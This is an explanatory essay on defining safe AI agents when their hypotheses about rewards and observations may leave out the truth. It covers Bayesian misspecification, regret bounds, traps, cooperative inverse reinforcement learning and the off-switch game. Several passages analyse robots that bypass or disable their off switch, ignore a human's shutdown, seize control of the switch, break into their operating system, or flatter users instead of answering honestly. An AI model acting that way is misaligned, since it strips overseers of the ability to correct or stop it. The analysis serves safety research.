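# Defining safe agents without assuming the right set of hypotheses about rewards and observations

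## What is a well-specified hypothesis space, and why does a definition of safety depend on one?

A hypothesis space is the set of possibilities an agent considers when learning about the world and the people it acts for. The space is well-specified (learning theorists say realizable) if it contains the truth, and misspecified if it does not. Several formal definitions of a safe agent come with guarantees that hold only when the space is well-specified. One of the best known is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed as a formal definition of value alignment in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Another is the subjective regret bound, which limits an agent's losses as measured by its user's own beliefs and preferences. Researchers have since tried to rely on a weaker condition. Some compare the agent with a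 safe default or limit how far it strays from familiar behaviour, while others let its hypotheses describe only part of the world or have it defer to a person.

### Agents, beliefs and rewards

An agent alternates between taking actions and receiving observations. Its environment is whatever produces the observations. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, for every history of actions and observations. A reward is a number that scores each step, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

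The agent does not know which environment it is in. In the standard treatment it starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis $h$ a probability $P(h)$, and revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever evidence $e$ comes in:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

A hypothesis that made the evidence likely gains probability, and one that made it unlikely loses some. The revised probabilities are the posterior.

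Textbook agents receive their reward as a signal. An agent meant to serve a person often has no such signal, because people find it hard to write down what they want, so the agent has to work out the reward from what the person does. To do this, it needs hypotheses about the reward and an observation model, which specifies how likely each piece of evidence is given the reward and the state of the world. The human model is the part of the observation model that describes how a person with given goals and beliefs would act or answer.

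Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a human model that covers many kinds of evidence at once, from demonstrations to spoken instructions. They treat whatever the person does as a choice $c$ from a set of options, and assume that better options are exponentially more likely:

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

Here $r(c)$ is the reward of the robot behaviour that option $c$ brings about, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose a robot is about to drive over a rug, and its owner can either stop it or let it go on. The owner switches it off. The robot considers two rewards, which it initially thinks are equally likely. Crossing the rug is 2 points worse than stopping under the first reward and 2 points better under the second. If $\beta = 1$, the switch-off makes the first reward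 about 7.4 times as likely as the second. If $\beta = 0.1$, which describes a much more erratic owner, it becomes only about 1.2 times as likely. If $\beta$ were negative, the owner would tend to pick the worse option, so the robot should treat the switch-off as evidence for the second reward.

The list of rewards is the same in all three cases, so an agent can have the true reward on its list and still settle on a false one because its account of the person is wrong. Jeon and colleagues point out a related danger. When nobody shows the person an explicit set of options, the robot has to assume one, and it may assume the wrong one.

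### Regret, and how a bound on it can make an agent safe

To say how well an agent learns, theorists compare it with an ideal competitor that knew the facts all along. Write $\mathrm{EU}_\mu(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, with later rewards discounted. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines regret in the usual way, as the best expected total that any policy could reach in that environment, minus the total that the agent's own policy reaches:

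$$\mathrm{Reg}_\mu(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \mathrm{EU}_\mu(\pi') - \mathrm{EU}_\mu(\pi)$$

A regret bound is a proved upper limit on this quantity for every environment $\mu$ in a stated class. Any learner makes mistakes at first, so the usual requirement allows some regret, but total regret must grow more slowly than the length of time the agent plans for. The average loss per step then approaches zero, and in this precise sense the agent has learned its environment.

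This performance guarantee is also a safety guarantee if the reward captures what the user cares about. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) gives a deliberately silly example in which the objective is that the agent should not kill anyone, so a guarantee of a high score is a guarantee of few deaths. More generally, let the reward be the one the user really has, scaled so that the best attainable total is 1. Suppose a theorem limits the agent's regret to 0.01, and some blunder would lose at least half of the attainable value. Every choice the agent makes either matches the best policy or adds to the regret, so the probability of the blunder times 0.5 cannot exceed 0.01, and the agent commits it at most 2% of the time. Nobody has to describe the blunder in advance, because the reward already reflects how much the user would mind it.

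A bound of 0.6 would not rule out this blunder, and a bound on the wrong reward would not rule out any blunder. The guarantee also covers only environments in the stated class. If the real environment or the real user falls outside that class, the theorem is still true but does not limit what the agent will do.

### What a Bayesian learner does when the truth is missing

It would be comforting if an agent with a misspecified space at least became unsure of itself. A coin shows that it need not. The coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, a 0.3 chance of heads and a 0.8 chance of heads, and starts with even odds between them. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds in favour of 0.3 are

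$$\frac{0.3^{50} \times 0.7^{50}}{0.8^{50} \times 0.2^{50}} = \left(\frac{0.21}{0.16}\right)^{50} \approx 800{,}000.$$

The agent is now all but certain that tails is more than twice as likely as heads. If it were right, 100 tosses would produce 50 or more heads only about twice in 100,000 tries, and most statisticians would reject the hypothesis. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, and the alternative of 0.8 fits the tosses far worse. If a ticket that pays a dollar on tails costs 60 cents, the agent will buy it, because it values the ticket at 70 cents. The ticket is worth 50 cents, so the agent loses ten cents a toss on average for as long as the game lasts.

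*Which Misspecifications Persist* notes that a purely Bayesian agent can never come to give positive probability to a process outside its prior, however much data it sees. Bayesian updating multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by some factor, so a probability that starts at zero stays at zero.

The general result goes back to Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, who showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up inside a fixed set of hypotheses even though none of them is true. These are the hypotheses closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution $p$ and a hypothesis $q$, the divergence is

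$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

the average amount per observation by which the truth outscores the hypothesis in log-probability. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the posterior gathers around the minimizers of this divergence in much richer spaces too. For the fair coin, the divergence is 0.087 for the hypothesis of 0.3 and 0.223 for that of 0.8. The gap of 0.136 per toss adds up to 13.6 over 100 tosses, and $e^{13.6}$ is the 800,000 from before.

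The closest hypothesis is only closer than the others in the space, and the theorem does not limit how far it can be from the truth. The divergence also does not weight errors by how much they matter to the user. The closest hypothesis can therefore predict nearly everything the agent sees and still be badly wrong about the one rare event that the user cares about most.

Berk's set can contain several hypotheses, and he gave an example in which the posterior never settles among them. Autzen (2018), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, discusses an agent who watches a fair coin while convinced that it is biased one way or the other. Suppose the agent's two hypotheses are that the probability of heads is 0.3 or 0.7, which are equally far from the truth. The odds in favor of 0.7 are then $(7/3)^d$, where $d$ is the number of heads minus the number of tails. After 100 tosses,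 a difference of ten is quite ordinary, and it gives odds of about 4,800 to 1. Over an endless run, $d$ changes sign again and again, so the agent keeps moving from near-certainty in one false hypothesis to near-certainty in the other.

A Bayesian agent predicts almost as well as its best hypothesis even when none of its hypotheses is true. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, explains this by comparing hypotheses to experts whom the agent trusts to different degrees. If the agent gives hypothesis $h$ prior probability $\pi(h)$, it must give any sequence of evidence at least $\pi(h)$ times the probability that $h$ gives it. Its total log-loss as a predictor is therefore at most $\log(1/\pi(h))$ greater than that of $h$. According to the survey, the posterior may still oscillate forever, probabilities may not match frequencies,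 and estimates of averages, hidden variables and causal structure may all be bad. Of these problems, bad estimates of hidden variables are the worst for safety, because a person's reward is a hidden variable. The agent sees what people do but never sees the reward itself, so it can predict their behaviour well and still be wrong about their goals.

Changing the updating rule helps in some cases. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) describes a rule under which an agent's predictions approach the closest mixture of its hypotheses, whereas a Bayesian agent's predictions approach the closest single hypothesis. An agent using this rule would learn to predict our first coin correctly, since a 60:40 mixture of 0.3 and 0.8 equals one half. If the hypotheses were 0.6 and 0.8, no mixture would equal one half, so its predictions would still be wrong.

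A misspecified model causes more trouble when the agent acts as well as observes, because its actions then affect what it observes. Such an agent can settle into what economists call a Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which its actions are optimal given its beliefs, and its beliefs fit the data from those actions as well as its model allows. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies this idea to an AI system that can answer honestly or flatter the user. Let $p_H$ and $p_S$ be the objective probabilities that honesty and flattery succeed. An agent with a correct model ends up honest whenever $p_H > p_S$, but with the paper's misspecified model, honesty is guaranteed only if $p_H > 0.5 > p_S$. If honesty succeeds 90% of the time and flattery 60%, for example, the agent with the correct model ends up honest, but the agent with the misspecified model may not.

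### Traps

A well-specified space is not always enough either. For example, suppose an agent must press one of two buttons. One leads to a state with reward 1 at every later step, the other leads to a state with reward 0, and the agent can never leave either state. The good button is A under hypothesis X and B under hypothesis Y. Before pressing a button, the agent can't observe anything that would help it tell which hypothesis is right.

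Suppose the agent presses A with probability $p$. Its regret per step is then $1-p$ if X is true and $p$ if Y is true. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is at least $1/2$. Over $T$ steps, the agent therefore loses at least $T/2$ under at least one of the hypotheses. Because this loss grows linearly with time, no agent has a useful regret bound over both hypotheses. Kosoy gives a similar example, in which two environments differ only in which action is fatal.

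Pressing the wrong button is a trap, an action that loses long-term value which no later action can recover. Even an agent with a confident prior faces this problem. If it gives X a probability of 99%, it presses A and expects to lose 1%, but if Y is true, it loses everything. It does well on average over its prior, but it cannot have a guarantee that holds for every hypothesis. The same is true of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized model of perfect intelligence, whose prior covers all computable environments. That class contains pairs like X and Y, so AIXI has no regret bound over it.

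According to Kosoy, most of the literature avoids traps by assuming that the environment has none, or by dividing time into episodes and not counting damage from earlier episodes against the agent. Algorithms that achieve low regret by this lenient measure across a broad class of environments keep trying random actions and eventually enter every trap they encounter. That may be acceptable in a video game, but Kosoy gives spacecraft and surgery as examples where it is not.

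The only solution is to know something about the dangers beforehand, which here means excluding some hypotheses. As the coin example suggests, a larger hypothesis space is more likely to contain the truth. But it is also more likely to contain two hypotheses that disagree about which button is fatal, so a designer cannot escape misspecification just by including every hypothesis.

### Why a real agent's hypotheses leave out the truth

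A hypothesis space can't include everything in any case. A real agent is a physical part of its environment, so a complete model of the environment would include a complete model of the agent, which *Embedded Agency* argues the agent can't hold. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) represents the agent as a finite machine running inside a larger computation, and finds that the environment must have greater capacity than any agent within it, however much the agent grows. The paper's environment is unbounded by construction, so the result is better read as a formalization of the idea than as new evidence about physics.

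An agent much smaller than the world might still have a hypothesis that gives the right odds for everything it will ever observe, just as an agent that predicts coin tosses needs only one number and can ignore the coin's atoms. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's 2023 overview of her research programme, gives a stronger argument, based on computation. To act well, an agent has to find a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis it considers, and this usually requires being able to simulate each one. Simulating a world full of people and other computers takes more computation than the agent has, so the hypotheses it can use are simpler than the world it lives in.

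Other agents create a further difficulty that would remain even with unlimited computing power. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice by simulating her, neither simulation ever finishes. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a map of an unfinished road. If the builders will see the map and then build so as to prove it wrong, no accurate map exists, so assuming that one of the mapmaker's candidates is true leads to a contradiction. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem, which is to find a class of strategies that contains each player's own best strategy and lets every player give some probability to what the others really do. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) recounts a series of impossibility results from the 1990s onwards and then gives a solution. Its players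 consult a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device itself.

The solution is a mathematical advance, but a designer could not implement it directly. Its strategies are only limit-computable, which means a program can produce better and better approximations to them but can never determine how good the current one is. Kosoy also objects that there are many different reflective oracles and the solution requires all players to share one, as if someone had coordinated their designs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the result to agents that are part of their own environment, but it also relies on oracles. The coordination objection is serious for an agent meant to serve people, because the other player is often the user, who has beliefs about the agent but does not share its oracle.

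### Starting from the criterion

A definition of safety can guide the search for safe algorithms even if real agents fail to meet its conditions. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* contrasts her approach with that of many researchers, who start with an algorithm that might plausibly scale up to AGI, such as a deep neural network, and look for ways to make it safe. Kosoy first looks for a precise criterion such that any algorithm that meets it would be safe, then for an algorithm that provably meets it. A regret bound in the user's reward is one such criterion. An AI that seized control of its own off-switch would presumably score badly by that reward, so a proof of low regret would rule out the seizure without mentioning off-switches.

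That essay expresses doubt that such indirect arguments will carry over to powerful systems. According to the essay, these systems will probably build up their picture of the world by planning and by reflecting on their own thinking, much as an agent does, and the strange failures would probably have to be excluded directly before there was any chance of proving a regret bound. The framework itself also has a gap, because a bound on what an agent achieves through its official outputs does not cover an agent that breaks into the operating system it runs on. Kosoy's programme has to deal with that case separately.

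Kosoy defends proofs by arguing that they turn a vague worry about a whole system into a list of assumptions that people can check one at a time. She argues that experiments alone give little reason for confidence about new domains or larger scales. She compares this to computer security, where a provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password, but a proof is still far better than a string of rules of thumb. One of the assumptions is that the hypothesis space contains the truth, and she counts its failure among the open problems of her own programme. Learning theorists understand misspecified spaces fairly well for agents that only predict, but much less well for agents that act and can make permanent mistakes.

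## What does cooperative inverse reinforcement learning define and prove?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what reward someone is pursuing from how they behave. A robot could use it to learn what its owner wants and then pursue the same reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in this plan. The first is that the robot would adopt the owner's reward as its own. If she makes coffee every morning, the robot should learn to bring her coffee, but it shouldn't start wanting coffee itself. Having the robot maximize the owner's reward fixes this. The second flaw is that IRL assumes an expert who does the task efficiently, as if no robot were watching. Someone who quickly makes herself a cup of coffee doesn't show the robot where she keeps the spare coffee or what happens if the pot stays on the hot plate. A person who wanted the robot to learn would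 explain these things, and a robot that wanted to help would ask. Cooperative IRL (CIRL) allows for both the explaining and the asking by treating the interaction as a game.

### The definition

A CIRL game has two players, a human $\mathbf{H}$ and a robot $\mathbf{R}$, and consists of

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^{\mathbf{H}}, \mathcal{A}^{\mathbf{R}}\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle.$$

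*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a kitchen as its example. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or a tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), and she can't simply tell the robot which. The game has the following parts.

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of world states. In the kitchen, a state records how much of each ingredient the players have prepared.
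- $\mathcal{A}^{\mathbf{H}}$ and $\mathcal{A}^{\mathbf{R}}$ are the actions open to the human and the robot. Each can prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing.
- $T(s' \mid s, a^{\mathbf{H}}, a^{\mathbf{R}})$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
- $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters $\theta$, here the two recipes.
- $R(s, a^{\mathbf{H}}, a^{\mathbf{R}}; \theta)$ is the reward. It is 1 if the players complete the recipe that the human wants and 0 otherwise.
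- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ is the prior over starting states and reward parameters, for example an empty counter and even odds on the two recipes.
- $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which sets how much less later rewards count.

The game starts with a random draw of $s_0$ and $\theta$ from $P_0$. Both players know $P_0$, but only the human sees $\theta$, which stays the same for the whole game. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. They share the same reward, although the robot never observes it. An optimal solution is a pair of policies that maximizes

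$$J(\pi^{\mathbf{H}}, \pi^{\mathbf{R}}) = \mathbb{E}_{(s_0,\theta)\sim P_0}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^{\mathbf{H}}_t, a^{\mathbf{R}}_t; \theta)\right].$$

The human and the robot both get less reward when the robot doesn't know the reward function, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though the definition doesn't require either.

### Reducing the game to a single decision-maker

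Each player's best policy depends on the other's, which makes the game hard to solve directly. General algorithms for cooperative games in which the players hold different information can take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a CIRL game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is easier to solve. A POMDP has a single agent that can't see the full state and keeps a probability distribution over possible states.

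The single agent is an imaginary coordinator who doesn't know $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a decision rule, which lists an action for every possible $\theta$. The human takes the action listed for her own $\theta$. The coordinator sees this action and updates its belief about $\theta$ by Bayes' rule. If the rule was "tomatoes for soup, nothing for a sandwich", a single step reveals the recipe. The hidden state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, so the POMDP has $|\mathcal{S}| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states. For every pair of policies in the game, the POMDP has a policy that earns the same total reward. So some optimal pair depends on the past only through the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$.

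The coordinator still has many options at every step, because it picks one of $|\mathcal{A}^{\mathbf{H}}|^{|\Theta|}$ decision rules and one of $|\mathcal{A}^{\mathbf{R}}|$ robot actions. In a kitchen with two ingredients and six recipes, each player has three actions, so there are $3^6 \times 3 = 2{,}187$ combinations.

The optimal pair of policies is the best the human and robot could do if they agreed on them before the human learned $\theta$. In a real kitchen, no coordinator arranges that agreement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow her half of it. They leave for later work how two independent players would arrive at matching policies.

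### Why an isolated expert can be a poor teacher

In an apprenticeship, the human acts while the robot learns, and then the robot works alone. It then gets no more evidence about $\theta$, so its best policy is to act as if the average reward under its belief were the true one.

The 2016 paper's example is a small office-supplies business. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A human who ignored the robot would make two of whichever item she valued more, and would make one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this responds to two of the same item by making 90 more of it, and to one of each by making 50 of each.

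Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. If the human makes two staples, she earns 1.02 and the robot's 90 staples add 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one paperclip and one staple, she earns only 1, but the robot then makes 50 of each and the total is 51. Her own items earn 0.02 less, and the robot's earn 4.1 more. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth $92(1-\theta)$, which equals 51 when $\theta = 41/92$, or about 0.446. By symmetry, she should make one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between $41/92$ and $51/92$. The robot's best response stays the same, so each policy is a best response to the other.

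This proves that expert behaviour isn't always the best demonstration. The theorem doesn't quantify the gain from a better demonstration, and the gain here is small. Only about 11% of possible values of $\theta$ fall in that range, and the average gain is about 0.27 on a total of 69.

The loss is much larger if the robot starts out leaning towards the wrong goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a human and a robot who build one of two block shapes together. Call the shapes A and B. At a certain point the human can place a block on the side or on top. Someone who wants A must place it on the side, while for B either placement is equally good, so an isolated expert who wants B picks each half the time. If the robot's prior probability for A is $b$, a block on the side raises it to

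$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

With $b = 0.25$ this is only 0.4, so the robot completes B. It also completes B if she places the block on top, so a human who wants A can't get it. A different human model, in which she takes the robot's response into account, would help. Assuming more competence wouldn't, because the robot already assumes that she is perfectly rational. Under the new model, someone who wants B would place the block on top, because that rules out A. A block on the side therefore means that the human wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that for a class of games in which goals and actions can be matched up unambiguously, one round of this reasoning yields an optimal pair of policies.

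### The navigation experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested instructive demonstrations in a simulated grid world. A simulated human steered the robot for the first half of each game, and the robot then started from a random position and steered itself for the second half. The reward of each square was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features. The robot knew the features but not the weights, and it had a uniform prior between $-1$ and 1 for each weight. It estimated the weights with maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that assumes a noisy expert.

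One simulated human simply collected as much reward as possible. The other chose her path $\tau$ by the rule

$$\tau^{\mathbf{H}} = \arg\max_\tau \; \phi(\tau)^\top\theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2.$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ is the sum of the features along the path, $\phi_\theta$ is the sum the robot would expect from someone with weights $\theta$, and $\eta$ sets how much reward the human will sacrifice to communicate. In the paper's illustrated example, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that area was. The instructive human visited both good areas.

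The experiment tested both kinds of human on each of 500 random sets of weights. With the instructive human, the robot had lower regret, and its inferred reward was closer to the true reward on two measures of distance (all $F > 962$, $p < .0001$). The advantage was very consistent, but the conditions were favourable because both humans were programs and the robot could always represent the true reward.

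A follow-up varied how competent the robot expected the human to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfection instead, the human can't show which reward she has, because many rewards share the same optimal path.

### A faster algorithm and a less rational human

The coordinator considers every decision rule for the human, including absurd ones. Malik and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant. A plan $\sigma$ for the robot consists of an action $a^{\mathbf{R}}$ now and a follow-up plan $v(a^{\mathbf{H}})$ for each thing the human might do. Given a plan, the algorithm can calculate what each human action is worth for each $\theta$. A rational human takes the best one, so the algorithm can ignore all the others. Writing $s$ for the pair of world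 state and $\theta$, and $\alpha_\sigma(s)$ for the value of following plan $\sigma$ from $s$, the new update is

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^{\mathbf{H}}} \sum_{s'} T(s, a^{\mathbf{H}}, a^{\mathbf{R}}, s')\, \alpha_{v(a^{\mathbf{H}})}(s').$$

Malik and colleagues prove that this still finds an optimal policy. The number of options at each step falls from $|\mathcal{A}^{\mathbf{H}}|^{|\Theta|}|\mathcal{A}^{\mathbf{R}}|$ to $|\mathcal{A}^{\mathbf{R}}|$. In the kitchen with six recipes, it falls from 2,187 to 3. With three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. The standard method ran out of memory with four or more recipes, but the new one solved the game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

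The original reduction gives the robot an optimal policy only if the human is perfectly rational. The new update can drop this assumption by replacing the maximum over the human's actions with an average weighted by their probabilities. She can then make mistakes, for example by following the exponential choice rule from the rug example. But the robot needs a correct model of her, including the probabilities of her mistakes, and these must depend on the actions' true long-run values, which take the robot's future behaviour into account.

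Solving larger games also showed how a human can best teach the robot. In one solution, the robot starts with meat. The human starts with tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Waiting is wasteful, but preparing bread or more meat would be more likely to confuse the robot. In kitchens with three ingredients, the optimal pair always made the right meal, whereas an IRL pair failed up to half the time. The advantage depends on the human's cooperation, since simulated humans who didn't teach got the right meal only about 70% of the time, and about 40% if they were also prone to error. Malik and colleagues also found some signs of teaching in a small pilot study with real people, but they describe the study as very preliminary.

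### The off-switch game

The best-known safety argument built on CIRL concerns an agent's off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action whose value to the human is $U_a$. The human knows $U_a$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

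Suppose the action is worth $+10$ with probability 0.6 and $-20$ with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$ on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational human permits the action when it is worth $+10$ and presses the switch when it is worth $-20$. Waiting is therefore worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$.

The incentive to wait, $\Delta$, is the value of waiting minus the value of the next best option. For a rational human,

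$$\Delta = \min\{\mathbb{E}[U_a \mid U_a > 0]\Pr(U_a>0),\; \mathbb{E}[-U_a \mid U_a<0]\Pr(U_a<0)\},$$

which here is the smaller of 6 and 8. The incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's decision is valuable because it depends on $U_a$. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth $-1$ and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

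A robot that is sure of $U_a$ has nothing to learn from the human, so it gains nothing by waiting, and it prefers not to wait if she might make a mistake. The table keeps the same two payoffs but varies the robot's confidence. The last column assumes that the human decides wrongly with a fixed probability, and shows how high that probability can be before the robot does better by not waiting.

| Probability that the action is worth +10 | Act at once | Wait for a rational human | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
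|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

The robot in the last row bypasses anyone who errs more than about one time in fifty, which is right if its 99% confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off.

They also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about $U_a$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

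$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi^{\mathbf{H}}] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

The term $\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi^{\mathbf{H}}]$ measures how much more likely the human is to permit the action as its value rises, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty strengthens the incentive to wait only if she is more likely to permit the action when its value is higher. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

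Making the robot as unsure as possible would make it less useful, because a robot that is too unsure can't tell which actions are worth proposing. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty was exactly that given by Bayes' rule, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. They note that the human is the robot's only source of information in this game. If there were others, the robot might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. They left the effects of a misspecified model to future work.

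### How far assistance games have scaled

Most later authors call CIRL games assistance games. Most of the games solved before 2025 had around ten possible rewards or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created one in a version of Minecraft, where a player builds a house and the assistant helps without seeing the blueprint. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and each cell can hold one of ten block types, so there are over $10^{400}$ possible goals. Placing or removing a block earns 1 point if it brings the house closer to the blueprint and loses 1 point if it takes the house further from it.

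Ordinary reinforcement learning did poorly because most of the assistant's blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts which block belongs in each cell and what the human will do next, and a separate tree search uses these predictions to plan the assistant's actions. In tests on new houses, a simulated human working alone completed 71% of a house with 200 building actions. The human completed 74% with 191 actions when helped by the best version of ordinary reinforcement learning, and 80% with 158 when helped by AssistanceZero.

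For the study with real people, the researchers trained the assistant with a better human model, which combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 building sessions. Participants rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistant than when they worked alone.

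So a huge reward space is no longer an obstacle in itself. But this reward space was still well-specified, since the network could represent every possible house, and the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses. The method also solves only part of the original game. It fixes a human model first and then looks for the assistant's best response, so the simulated human never learns how to teach this particular assistant.

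Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the framework to assistants that use language models. They also assume a fixed model of the user. When a request is ambiguous, a language model generates a few things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The assistant simulates possible answers to a question and asks it only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user. On a benchmark of household tasks, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. An assistant fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The users were simulated, and the paper describes testing with real users as an important next step. Nobody has to write out the hypothesis space in advance, but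 the assistant can't act on the user's true intent unless the language model generates it.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a game of $T$ rounds in which the person's preference can change from round to round. Their efficient algorithms guarantee the players a share of $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ and so becomes negligible per round. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Their assistant needs no prior over preferences, but it sees the reward after every round, which a CIRL robot never does, and the person has to follow the algorithm written for her.

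### What the optimum guarantees

An optimal pair of policies earns the highest possible expected value under the prior. This value is an average over everyone the robot might be serving, so an optimal pair can still harm some of them. Suppose a meal is worth 10 to most people but -800 to the one person in a thousand who has an allergy. Asking about allergies lowers the value by 1, and anyone with the allergy then gets no meal. Serving without asking is worth $9.99 - 0.80 = 9.19$ on average and asking first is worth $9.99 - 1 = 8.99$, so the optimal robot doesn't ask. If one person in a hundred actually has the allergy, serving without asking is worth only 1.9, while asking first would be worth 8.9. The robot's list of possible people is complete in this example, and only its prior is wrong. Optimality is also a property of the pair, so it guarantees nothing about the robot's policy when the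 human doesn't follow hers.

The definition needs correct hypotheses in each of these places:

- The reward space $\Theta$ has to contain the person's true reward, which also has to stay the same throughout the game.
- The prior $P_0$ has to give the right odds for rewards and starting states. The person has to know it too, since she uses it to predict what the robot will conclude from her actions.
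- The human model has to be accurate, including about the person's mistakes and any signals she uses. A robot that takes waiting to mean "sandwich" will misread someone who is just slow.
- The dynamics $T$ have to be right for the robot to foresee the results of its own actions. They also affect what it learns about the person, because a robot that mistakes the oven's button for the dishwasher's will conclude that someone who presses it wants clean plates.
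- The states and actions have to include everything that matters to the reward. If the state of the kitchen leaves out whether the stove is on, no $\theta$ can express that the person wants it off.

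## What happens when the true reward is not among those the agent considers?

In the off-switch game, the robot waits because the human's decision gives it information about the value of its action. A robot that has already ruled out the reward that would lead the human to stop it has no such reason to wait.

### The off-switch game with a missing hypothesis

The action from before is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. A robot that knew these odds valued acting at −2 and waiting at 6, so it waited. If its designers leave the −20 case out of its reward space, the robot is certain that the action is worth +10. It then values acting and waiting equally at 10, because it expects the human to let it go ahead. The slightest disadvantage to waiting, such as a second's delay or a small chance of human error, is enough to make it act. For example, if the robot expects the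 human to press the switch by mistake one time in a hundred, it values waiting at only 9.9. The true odds haven't changed, so by acting the robot gets −2 on average instead of the 6 it would get by waiting.

Shouting at the robot doesn't help. The only reward on its list makes stopping a mistake, so it concludes that she made one.

The same problem can also arise if the designers include the harm but understate it, say at −1 instead of −20. The robot then values acting at $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 1 = 5.6$ and waiting at 6, so it expects to gain only 0.4 by waiting. It bypasses anyone it expects to err more than about 6% of the time, whereas with the correct figure it would have tolerated an error rate of up to 43%.

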